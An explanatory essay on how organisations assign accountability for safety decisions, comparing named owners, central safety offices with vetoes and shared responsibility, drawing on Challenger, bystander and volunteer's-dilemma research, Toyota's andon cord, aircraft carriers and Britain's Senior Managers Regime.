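# Accountability for safety decisions inside organisations: single owners, central safety offices and shared responsibility

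## What it means to own a safety decision

A safety decision is a judgement that something is safe enough to launch, sell or keep running. Airlines, oil companies, banks, hospitals, space agencies and software firms all make such judgements, usually with incomplete evidence and under financial or deadline pressure. Some give the decision to one named person, often the manager who runs the product. Some set up a central safety office, a unit outside the product and operating teams that works mainly on safety, and give it the power to refuse approval. Others treat safety as the job of everyone involved. Many organisations combine these approaches, and people disagree about which works best partly because they use the word "own" to mean different things.

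Responsibility is a duty to do a task, and several people can hold it at once. Accountability is having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Authority is the recognised power to make a decision and get others to carry it out. In 2023 HSSIB, the body that investigates safety failures in English health care, drew a similar distinction between responsibility and accountability. It said that everyone has some responsibility, such as reporting unsafe conditions, while an accountable person is responsible for the systems and processes that assure safety. The terms are still easy to confuse. French, German, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility".

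The most usable definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing safety data does not meet this definition, because a company can be transparent without any particular forum being able to question it. The actor need not be punished every time, since the possibility of consequences is enough, and these can be as informal as a ruined reputation.

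Bovens also counts a veto among the possible consequences, since a forum may block or amend the actor's decision. This is slightly at odds with his view that accountability concerns past conduct. A safety office's review of a product before it ships combines accountability with a veto, because the product manager has to justify the plan to the office and the office's refusal changes the plan. It is easier to keep the two separate and use "veto" to mean the power to stop something that others want to do.

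A forum can have powers and not use them. *Living Accountability* (Romzek, 2015) describes a case at the US patent office, where some remote staff had lied about their hours. Supervisors found evidence of fraud and asked for a review of employee records, but top officials refused, and few of those who had lied faced discipline.

### One release, from test bench to review

A hypothetical company makes electric bikes, scooters and garden tools, each with its own product team. All three products use the same battery pack, which a single safety team tests. The bike team has written new charging software that halves the charging time and fixes a fault that occasionally cuts the motor in traffic. Shops want it before spring. In testing, 3 of 400 packs run hotter than the company's limit when charging in a warm room, though none catches fire. One engineer blames a poor batch of cells and another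 blames the software.

The bike engineers and the safety team gather this evidence. The head of safety then recommends holding the software for four weeks to test more packs, but the head of bikes wants to ship. The head of bikes belongs to line management, the chain of managers who run products or operations and answer for output, cost and schedule, and will find it hard to explain four weeks of lost spring sales to senior managers. Somebody has to decide. Depending on the rules, the head of safety may have a veto, and the chief executive may be able to overrule it, which means setting aside a safety recommendation or veto from a more senior position. Some months later, a board committee, a regulator or a court may review the decision. That reviewer is the forum, and without one, nobody is accountable for the release in Bovens's sense, even if a job description says that someone is.

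The head of safety reports to someone who decides his or her pay, promotion and dismissal. If that person is the head of bikes, recommending a wait could harm the head of safety's career.

Whoever makes a safety decision can be wrong in two ways. A false release lets through something unsafe, as when the software ships and battery packs burn in people's garages. The opposite error is a false stop, which blocks something safe. In that case the software is held back although the cells were to blame, and cyclists spend another month on bikes whose motors may cut out in traffic. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) develops a theory of organisational reliability that covers both errors, using the statistical terms type I and type II, and applies it to NASA.

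With the evidence fixed, reducing one error increases the other. If a single hot pack is enough to hold a release, the company will catch more bad software but also delay more good software. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, which the four extra weeks would provide. False releases are also easier to notice than false stops. A garage fire happens at a known time and place and probably leads to a legal claim. A false stop often goes unnoticed because the product never goes out, so nobody learns that it was fine. A forum that asks questions only after accidents will therefore mostly punish false releases.

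### Four ways to arrange the same decision

The company could settle the matter in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can stop the release | Who answers if packs burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named line manager owns it | Head of bikes | Head of bikes | Head of bikes |
| A central safety office can veto it | The product teams, unless the safety office objects | Head of safety, subject to the chief executive | Unclear, unless the rules settle it beforehand |
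| All teams share it | The three product teams and the safety team together | Any team that withholds its agreement, at least on paper | The company as a whole, or nobody in particular |
| A named owner decides and a separate office can veto | Head of bikes | Head of bikes or head of safety, the latter subject to the chief executive | Head of bikes for the release, head of safety for letting it pass |

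The accountable owner is the one named person who answers for a safety decision. If that person is the head of bikes, the board knows whom to call after a fire, and the head of bikes must explain why they rejected the advice to wait. Airlines follow a similar principle. *Guidance on Organisational Structures* (Clark, Gray and Sorensen, 2009), written for a European aviation working group, reports the position of the airlines' trade association, IATA, that the manager who runs the business unit is responsible for safety performance, not the safety manager. It also cites British guidance that the airline's top accountable manager should control finance and staffing and have final authority over operations. A person who must answer for safety needs the means to act on it. Named-owner laws in several industries rest on similar reasoning. The obvious worry is that the head of bikes must also answer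 for the spring sales, which could discourage them from waiting.

Giving the safety office a veto addresses that worry but creates another. Suppose the head of safety doesn't veto the software and battery packs catch fire. The head of bikes can say that the safety office passed it, and the head of safety can reply that the office only checks products and does not build them. Both have a point, so the company needs to decide in advance whether silence from the safety office counts as approval. If the head of safety objected and the chief executive overruled the objection, the chief executive is accountable, provided there is a written record.

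Under shared ownership, all four teams hold the commitment and no single team answers for it. Often each worker also has a stop-work right, which lets them halt an activity that looks unsafe without being penalised. Several health organisations told HSSIB that safety is everybody's responsibility, but HSSIB warned that some risks may go unmanaged unless accountability is specified. Bovens describes the difficulty as seen from outside the organisation, as the problem of many hands. Committees and departments each contribute a little, people leave before the results are known, and the organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

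A court or regulator facing our four teams would then have four unattractive options. It could treat the company as a single actor and fine it, without working out who did what. It could hold the chief executive to account for everything below. It could hold any member of the organisation answerable for the whole, which Bovens calls collective accountability and thinks hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. His example is a fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, where the director who ordered secret accounts, the finance head who condoned them and a statistician who merely processed data plainly did not deserve the same treatment. Or it could judge each person by their actual contribution. Bovens finds this the most morally defensible option, but it requires a record of contributions, which may not exist for a decision that four teams drifted into. He accepts that collective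 accountability can suit small bodies of equals, such as a cabinet, so it might work for four team heads who meet every week, but probably not for a firm of ten thousand people.

Combining a named owner with a separate veto gives each person a different decision to explain. The head of bikes explains why the software went out, the head of safety explains why the office did or did not object, and the chief executive explains any overruling. On paper this leaves the fewest gaps. Because two people must be satisfied, it should also produce fewer false releases and more false stops, if the two judge separately. The airline model has a named owner and independent safety advice, but no separate veto. Clark and colleagues recommend full accountability at the top, supported by an independent safety function that works with the top executive's authority. In the structure they describe from the UN's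 civil aviation body, the safety manager attends the senior safety board only as an adviser.

### Who answers, who can stop, who knows

The question of whether safety should have one owner or belong to everyone combines three questions that can have different answers: who answers for the decision, who can stop it, and who has the information. The failure on the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, on 28 January 1986, was over who had the information. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

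NASA had a clear chain of accountability for launches. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, contractors certified their parts in writing, managers at NASA's centres endorsed the certificates, and the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, Jesse Moore, chaired the final review. Many people could stop a launch or at least get one delayed. The day before the Challenger launch, the mission's management team had asked all its members to call if any problem arose.

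Most of the people who knew about the problem were engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters. They feared that cold would impair the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, and that evening Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour and came back in favour of launching. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. Moore, the programme manager and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

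The power to stop a launch was also flawed, because the same person could impose a constraint and waive it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal launch constraint after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, then waived it for six flights in a row. The three officials above him in the launch process knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy insisted that he had told everyone about the O-ring trouble and that the review records would confirm this, but the Commission examined the records and disagreed.

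The Rogers Commission concluded that the officials who approved the Challenger launch would very probably not have done so had they known all the facts. Hindsight may have influenced that conclusion, since it rests partly on the officials' own testimony, and few people in their position would have said otherwise. Still, it is hard to see how naming an accountable person more clearly would have helped, because NASA already had one and he had not heard all the facts.

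Seven of the nine airlines that replied to a survey by Clark and colleagues had a single senior manager with ultimate accountability for safety, and seven had a safety department reporting directly to the accountable manager. Only two mentioned formal meetings between the department and that manager. The others seemed to rely on day-to-day contact. Nine replies prove very little, as acknowledged in the guidance, but they suggest that companies find it easier to name an accountable manager than to set up a reliable way for bad news to reach that person.

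### Answering to several people at once

In practice, an accountable person usually has several forums to satisfy. Romzek became interested in accountability after hearing of a city administrator who received a professional award at lunch and lost his job at the city commission's meeting that evening. His peers and his employers were judging him by different standards.

In *Accountability in the Public Sector* (1987), Romzek and Dubnick sorted accountability into four kinds and used them to explain the Challenger accident. In *Accountability*, a set of university lecture notes, Imperial distinguishes the four by whether control comes from inside or outside the organisation and how tight it is. Bureaucratic accountability is tight internal control by a superior over a subordinate. Legal accountability is tight external control through laws and contracts. Professional accountability is loose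 internal control, in which managers defer to experts and let them use their judgement. Political accountability is loose external control, and means responding to constituents such as voters or elected officials.

The head of safety at the battery company could owe all four at once. The chief executive wants a quick answer, fellow engineers would think badly of anyone who signed off on three unexplained hot packs, product-safety law sets limits, and cyclists are writing in to complain about motors that cut out. Waiting would satisfy the engineers but annoy the cyclists, whose complaint is also about safety.

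Robert Lund was in this position in real life. As Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, he had presented the recommendation not to fly below 53 degrees. During the half hour that Thiokol spent off the line, a more senior manager, Jerald Mason, asked him to put on his management hat, and Lund joined in agreeing to launch. In the scheme's terms, a bureaucratic demand displaced a professional one. Thiokol was also under contract, and the Commission found that its management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

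Romzek and Dubnick argue that many of NASA's technical and managerial problems came from trying to meet demands that were each legitimate. They also argue that pursuing political and bureaucratic accountability distracted the agency from the professional standards that had been its strength. If they are right, adding another body that decision-makers must answer to can make a safety decision worse.

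The case for trusting the professionals is less clear than the events of that night suggest. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued hardest against the launch, told the Commission that his own chart of O-ring concerns also included the rationale for continuing to fly, and that test results had reassured him so long as conditions stayed within past experience. Engineers as well as managers had grown used to some damage. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the accident to understand how groups making decisions together come to depart from established norms. On that view, more deference to experts might have delayed this launch but left the habit of accepting damage in place. Romzek and Dubnick saw the reforms that NASA began after the accident as a further move away from professional accountability,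 and thought them as likely to deepen the agency's dilemmas as to improve its performance.

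## Shared responsibility: when nobody acts and when anybody can

When everybody shares a duty, such as the duty to report problems before Challenger's launch, it can go unmet even if nobody is lazy or callous. Psychologists and economists have found several reasons for this, mostly by studying strangers in laboratories, and some of those reasons apply to companies better than others.

### Waiting for somebody else

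In 1964 the New York Times reported that at least 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese and that none had called the police. Later research has questioned that account, but the report led the psychologists Darley and Latané to test whether people are less likely to act when other witnesses are present. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they seated each student alone in a small room to talk with others over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, until his microphone went dead about two minutes later. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know whether anyone else had gone for help.

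Of the students who believed that they alone could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the voice cut out. The figure fell to 62% among students who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

Darley and Latané had expected this for three reasons: the pressure to act no longer falls on one person, any blame for not acting is shared, and each witness can suppose that somebody else is already dealing with it. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students who thought others were listening said this had not affected what they did, although the figures show that it had. A company whose staff all say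 in a survey that they feel responsible for safety has therefore learned little about who will speak up.

Five hesitant witnesses could still be more likely to help between them than one conscientious witness, so the victim's chances have to be worked out separately. Darley and Latané gave a formula for this, which assumes that witnesses act independently. Applied to their own percentages, it gives the victim roughly an 85% chance of help before the fit ends, whether one, two or five people are listening. Help from a group of five would come later, though. After 45 seconds a lone witness had helped about half the time, while the calculated chance for a group of five was still zero.

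Later work found the effect to be real but moderate. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous situations and when the bystanders were not strangers, so the effect may be weaker among colleagues than in a laboratory. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, reported in The Psychologist, the presence of others mattered much less when the danger was greater. When a small, skinny man turned violent, 50% of participants who were alone went to help the woman he was with, against 6% of those who had company. When the man was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company helped.

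Danger is rarely that obvious in a product review. The battery company's three hot packs may only be a bad batch, so the situation looks more like the one with the skinny man.

Results from security camera footage are more hopeful. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about a tenth. This is compatible with the seizure experiment, because each person can become less likely to act while the group becomes more likely to. The camera research reviewed in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* also links success in calming a fight to larger groups whose members coordinate. But people in a street can see both the fight and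 one another, whereas four teams that each read a test report alone, on different days, are more like the students on the intercom.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models the problem as a game, a simplified situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Each of n people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts gives up c, which is less than b. They choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other. A person alone would act, because b − c is greater than zero, but each member of a group would rather a colleague did it.

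Let q be the chance that any one person stays silent. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b unless the other n − 1 people all stay silent too, so can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)). If one option were worth more, everyone would switch to it, so in a stable situation where all behave alike the two must be equal:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n people stay silent is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

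If each engineer would lose a tenth as much by objecting as they would gain if somebody objected, c/b is 0.1. With two such engineers, the chance that neither objects is 0.1 squared, or 1%. With ten, the chance that nobody objects is 0.1 to the power 10/9, or about 7.7%, and it approaches 10% as the group grows. The last column of the table shows the same calculation when c/b is 0.5.

| People who could act | Chance that each acts, c/b = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, c/b = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, c/b = 0.5 |
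|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 46% |

Adding more people does not make any of them better off. Weesie and Franzen (1998) point out in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* that each player can expect only b − c, the same as a person gets by simply acting.

The game also has n other stable outcomes, in each of which one particular person acts and everyone else relies on them. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, explains that theorists usually set these aside because players who cannot communicate have no way to settle who that person is. A company can settle it by naming an accountable owner, and in the model the risk that nobody acts then falls to zero. This supports having a single owner, but it assumes that the owner knows about the problem and gains more than they lose by acting. The head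 of bikes, for example, might lose more than they gain because they have to account for spring sales.

Laboratory tests support half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* that people volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But the share of groups in which nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, while the formula predicts that it should rise. Guha lists several other experiments with similar results, including one in which groups of more than nine always had at least one volunteer.

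One likely explanation is that people differ. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a group except one, and asked whether anybody would give up a small sum so that the unlucky member could be paid too. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered immediately, apparently because they wanted to be the one who helped. Between 17% and 42% refused even when nobody else could help. When the cost rose from $1 to $4, fewer people volunteered eagerly and more refused. A large group will probably contain somebody eager, which is enough if one person can solve the problem, but Bergstrom and colleagues add that it is not enough when the task needs many people.

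*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports the experiment closest to ordinary work among these. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people through an online job platform to rate forum comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to do another round. If anyone volunteered, the whole team got a bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and about 93% could recall the size of their team. Team size did matter for another set of workers, who were told that the extra round had no purpose beyond the money.

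This is encouraging for shared responsibility, since safety work has an obvious purpose. But at those rates, a team of three would still have no volunteer about one time in ten, and a team of 300 would waste effort, with more than 150 people doing a job that needed one. Workers might also volunteer less readily for a task that annoyed their boss.

### Effort and blame in a team

One person's action is enough in the volunteer's dilemma, but much safety work depends on everyone's combined effort. When several engineers each test part of a product, for example, a few diligent ones cannot make up for the rest. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) analysed teams whose members can see the total result but not how hard each of them worked. He proved that if such a team divides all its earnings among its members, no division will lead them all to put in the effort that would be best for the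 team as a whole.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the reasoning. Suppose four engineers are each working as hard as is best for the team, so the last hour each works earns the team about as much as skipping it would be worth to the engineer, say €100. If one of them skips that hour and nobody can tell who, deterring all four requires cutting everyone's pay by about €100, or €400 in total. But the team has lost only €100 of income, so if it shares out all that is left, the cuts total only €100 and at least one engineer gains by slacking.

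One solution is to pay each member a fixed sum if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. Somebody outside the team must then keep the money after a failure, or the members would share it. Holmstrom saw this as a reason firms with partly separate owners have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among those who do the work.

The model does not fit safety well. A company often cannot see even the total result, because a poorly tested battery pack can look the same as a well-tested one until it catches fire. A bonus that the whole team loses after an incident also gives every member a reason to keep incidents out of the records. Finally, the theorem assumes that people care only about money and effort, which the experiment with hate-speech ratings gives some reason to doubt.

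The blame people expect after a failure also affects how they behave before it. Darley and Latané thought that people hold back partly because they would share the blame and so feel it less, and in a large organisation they may not feel it at all. This is the problem of many hands again, which General Motors's committees later illustrated. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the problem in government well before Bovens wrote about it.

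Thompson thinks that investigators stop trying to hold individuals responsible too soon. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because it would clear each person in turn and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive who rewards staff for finishing quickly can be responsible for a skipped procedure without having foreseen which one it would be, if the executive knew that staff would probably skip something.

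Thompson concedes that after a great oil spill or a banking collapse, the harm can far exceed anything the individuals at fault could reasonably answer for. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor how the organisation makes decisions and to change that process, or recommend changes, when it looks dangerous. If a disaster follows from a flaw they ignored, it is clear who should answer for it. He admits the irony of adding more hands, though ones with more precisely defined duties. He also recognises that these overseers must be independent, yet will learn much of what they need to know from friends inside the organisation.

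### When the second checker relaxes

Organisations often respond to a missed fault by adding another person to check. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards might not make nuclear sites more secure. An added guard may help the thieves. Guards who know that others are on duty may pay less attention. And managers who believe they have a reliable backup may take bigger risks.

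Challenger is an example of misplaced trust in a backup. Each booster joint had two O-rings, and when Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA launch, it relied partly on the second one sealing if the first did not.

The psychologist Dietlind Cymek tested whether checkers relax in this way. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), she had people monitor an automated system, either alone or with a partner who had the same duty. Those with a partner checked the system less and missed more of its failures, and adding the second person brought no clear benefit. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the same five, and people working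 after the robot found 3.3, although both groups spent about as long looking. People may respond differently to a human colleague than to a robot, but the result suggests that a second checker can spend as long on the task and still pay less attention.

In a hospital study, *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Ideally, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, but this happened for only 36 doses (1%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%), the first nurse shared information that could sway the second, for example by reading out the answer. Only one nurse checked the other 231.

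Where policy required a double check, double-checked doses were not significantly less likely to contain an error than single-checked doses. The study included so few single-checked doses that it could have missed a modest benefit, and far too few independent checks to show whether those work. It is therefore evidence against double-checking as the nurses did it, but it does not settle whether double-checking can work in principle.

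When policy did not require a second check but nurses did one anyway, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have chosen to, or perhaps the nurses who asked for a second opinion were more careful to begin with. An observational study cannot separate these explanations. Either way, when the rules required two people to check, both almost always signed but they hardly ever made separate judgements, so calculations that assume independent reviewers overstate the benefit of such a rule.

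### Toyota's cord

The best case for shared responsibility comes from workplaces where anyone can interrupt the work. The standard example is Toyota's assembly lines, which Jeffrey Liker describes in *The Toyota Way* (2004). A worker who spots a defect, or cannot finish a job properly, pulls a cord that runs along the line. The line keeps moving, but the workstation's number lights up on an overhead board, called an andon, and a tune usually plays.

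A team leader, who looks after a handful of workers, then comes to help. The leader has until the car reaches the end of that workstation, usually less than a minute, to deal with the problem. If the leader manages this in time, they cancel the alarm and the line never stops. If not, that section halts, but a small stock of cars between sections allows the rest of the plant to carry on for a few minutes. Afterwards the team looks for the cause to prevent the same fault from coming back.

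Kazuhiro Mishina reported in a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant that a team member pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

The cord avoids several of the problems described above. A worker loses almost nothing by pulling it and does not have to judge whether the fault justifies stopping a factory. The board shows everyone which workstation has called, so nobody has to wonder whether someone else has already reported the fault. Anyone may raise a problem, but the alarm goes to one particular person, who is responsible for dealing with it.

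A cord in a different business probably won't achieve as much. Toyota's workers mostly catch faults that they can see and touch, and a false alarm delays them by seconds. Holding back the charging software costs the battery company four weeks of spring sales, and the evidence is a few warm packs that two engineers interpret differently, so people there will pull the cord far less often.

### Authority on the flight deck

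Aircraft carriers are closer to the hard cases, because mistakes on them kill people and delays matter. From the 1980s, researchers, mostly at Berkeley, studied why carriers, air traffic control and power companies had so few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), found that these organisations changed their structure depending on how busy they were. In quiet periods, a carrier runs as a strict hierarchy with standard procedures. When aircraft are landing every minute or so, rank matters less, and officers defer to whoever has the relevant skill or the best view of the problem, even if that person is much more junior. For certain emergencies, the crew switches to a third structure, with roles that everyone has rehearsed.

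The power to stop flight operations is spread even more widely. Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that the most junior sailor on deck can suspend them without asking a superior, and is obliged to when the situation calls for it. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong and often praise one publicly for being right. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe retell the story of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck. Because a loose tool can wreck a jet engine, the ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the commander commended the seaman at a formal ceremony.

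In *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), Weick and Roberts tried to explain why so much sharing did not lead to neglect. They argued that people on a flight deck pay attention to how their own task fits with everybody else's, a habit they called heedful interrelating. A sailor who secures an aircraft thinks about the pilot and about the crew who will move it next. When people do their own jobs competently but stop thinking about these connections, small errors begin to combine. On this account, shared responsibility works when people can see each other's work and understand how it affects their own, which the students on the intercom could not do.

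These studies cannot show that shifting authority made the organisations safer, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records. The findings may also not apply to other workplaces, since a carrier crew trains constantly, lives together and has no product to sell. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, which also had strict discipline and many backups. He found that those in charge often learned little from the near-accidents because they had reasons to protect themselves.

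The carriers are also a poor example of shared ownership, though they are often cited as one. The navy holds a ship's captain accountable for everything that happens aboard. A sailor who halts the landings has authority at that moment, but the captain remains accountable for the ship.

### Whether people use the right to stop

Many industrial companies now give every worker the right to stop work. Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, describe this "authority to stop" as part of the ordinary centrally controlled approach to safety. Managers keep the overriding authority over safety decisions, the workers' right complements it, and safety staff promote the right among front-line workers. A company can therefore grant the right without changing who makes any other decision.

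Good figures on how often workers use their authority to stop work are scarce. Companies count the stops that people report, and a low count can mean that the work is safe or that workers are afraid to speak up. Most research therefore relies on interviews and accident investigations. David Weber and colleagues (2018) examined what helps and what hinders stopping in *"We Can Stop Work, But Then Nothing Gets Done."* The title describes the difficulty well, since a worker who stops a job usually still has to finish it. Jop Havinga and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding to Stop Work or Deciding How Work Is Done?*, question whether stopping is the right thing to look for, because workers who sense danger often change how they do a job and carry on. Those adjustments may prevent a good deal of harm without appearing in a count of stops.

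A fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012 shows how the right to stop unsafe work can fail. Chevron's workers had that right. When staff found a leaking pipe in a unit that processes crude oil, they kept the unit running while they gathered to work out how to deal with it. More than two hours later the pipe ruptured and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped before or soon after it caught fire. Around 15,000 local people sought medical treatment. An investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board found that some of those present had doubts about keeping the unit running, but nobody had it shut down in time. It also found that employees had been reluctant to use their authority in the years before the fire.

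A shared right to stop is a volunteer's dilemma, so it doesn't necessarily get stronger as more people hold it, even if a shared duty to check gets weaker. In the Richmond fire, anyone could have acted and everyone would have been better off if somebody had, but each person could wait for somebody more senior. Weesie and Franzen give a committee member's decision to use a veto as an example of this dilemma. In their illustration, professors all want to block spending on student activities, but each would rather that a colleague took the blame for blocking it.

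The distinction between a shared duty to check and a shared right to stop still holds, but for more practical reasons. When people share a duty to check, each often does a little less because the others are there. A right to stop usually supplements an existing decision-maker, so if nobody uses it, the company is about where it would have been without it, unless managers start to treat workers' silence as proof of safety. The people who hold the right also see different things. Ten people who read the same report may all miss the same error, but a sailor who has dropped a tool knows something that nobody else on the ship does. Others can also see when someone pulls a stop cord, whereas a signature doesn't show whether a check was careful.

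Punishment can undo all of this, and the volunteer's dilemma gives an idea of how badly. Suppose ten people are free to speak up, and the harm to anyone who does is a tenth of what they gain from it. The chance that all ten stay silent is then 7.7%. It rises to 46% if a manager's anger increases the harm to half the gain, and falls to 0.6% if the harm is cut to a hundredth. The experiments found that real groups do better than the formula predicts, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the harm to people who speak up makes far more difference here than the number of people who are free to do it.

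Weesie and Franzen's work suggests another way to reduce that burden. They analysed a version of the game in which everyone who acts shares the burden equally, and predicted that people would be more willing to act. Answers from 465 participants in a survey of students in Berne supported this, though the exact percentages did not match the theory. Two engineers who sign an objection together each risk less than one who signs alone, so a company that wants to hear objections could accept joint ones.

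Giving thousands of people the right to stop work still has a downside for the company, because they will sometimes stop work that was safe. Toyota can tolerate that because a false stop lasts a minute or two, and even the Carl Vinson lost only part of a day's flying. If any engineer at the battery company could hold a release for four weeks, the head of bikes would soon want a say in who had that right. A system closer to Toyota's would let any engineer force a same-day review, in which one named person has to answer the objection in writing.

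## One named owner who answers for the outcome

Naming the head of bikes in a policy as the accountable owner of the charging software is easy, but the company also has to write down what that person owns and check that nothing is left without an owner. The three product heads could each have a complete job description while nobody owns the battery pack they share. The owner then needs the authority to hold the release and a budget that covers four more weeks of testing. They should record what they knew and the reasons for their decision, because otherwise a board that asks about a garage fire two years later will have only people's memories to rely on. A bad decision also has to have consequences for the owner, such as losing a bonus or the job.

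British banks, British military aviation and European drug makers work under rules meant to provide these things, and some AI companies now name an owner in their safety policies too.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded by creating the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to insurers in full since December 2018. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave towards customers and markets.

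The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. A regulator must approve anyone appointed to one of the most senior posts, such as chief executive, head of operations or chair of the audit committee. Each of these senior managers has a Statement of Responsibilities that lists what they answer for, and the firm draws up a map of its management structure, which should expose any gaps. The firm must assign some duties, including outsourcing and the handling of whistleblowers, to somebody on the map. Below the senior managers is a larger group of staff who could do serious harm, and the firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

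The regulator can penalise a senior manager for a failure in their area only if it shows that the firm broke a rule, that the breach fell within the manager's responsibilities, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that post could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament first passed a harsher version that would have required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped it before the regime began. In judging reasonable steps, the PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity, and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) adds how long the manager had been in the post and how much time there was to act, so a manager who has just inherited a problem gets more latitude than one who has overseen it for years.

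Each post normally has one holder. Two people can share a post, for example in a job share or during a handover, but the regulators then hold each of them accountable for all of it. Sharing a post therefore does not divide the blame, which removes one of the reasons Darley and Latané gave for bystanders holding back. The board also remains collectively responsible for the firm. Most firms told the PRA that individual and collective responsibility complement each other, though a few reported some tension.

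Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. Between January 2016 and late 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and most of the cases that ended in action concerned breaches of the older rules. Banks seldom report their own managers either. In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of 16 cases where they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, across some 7,850 senior management posts. The PRA had not formally rejected any candidate by then, but firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, some perhaps because a refusal looked likely.

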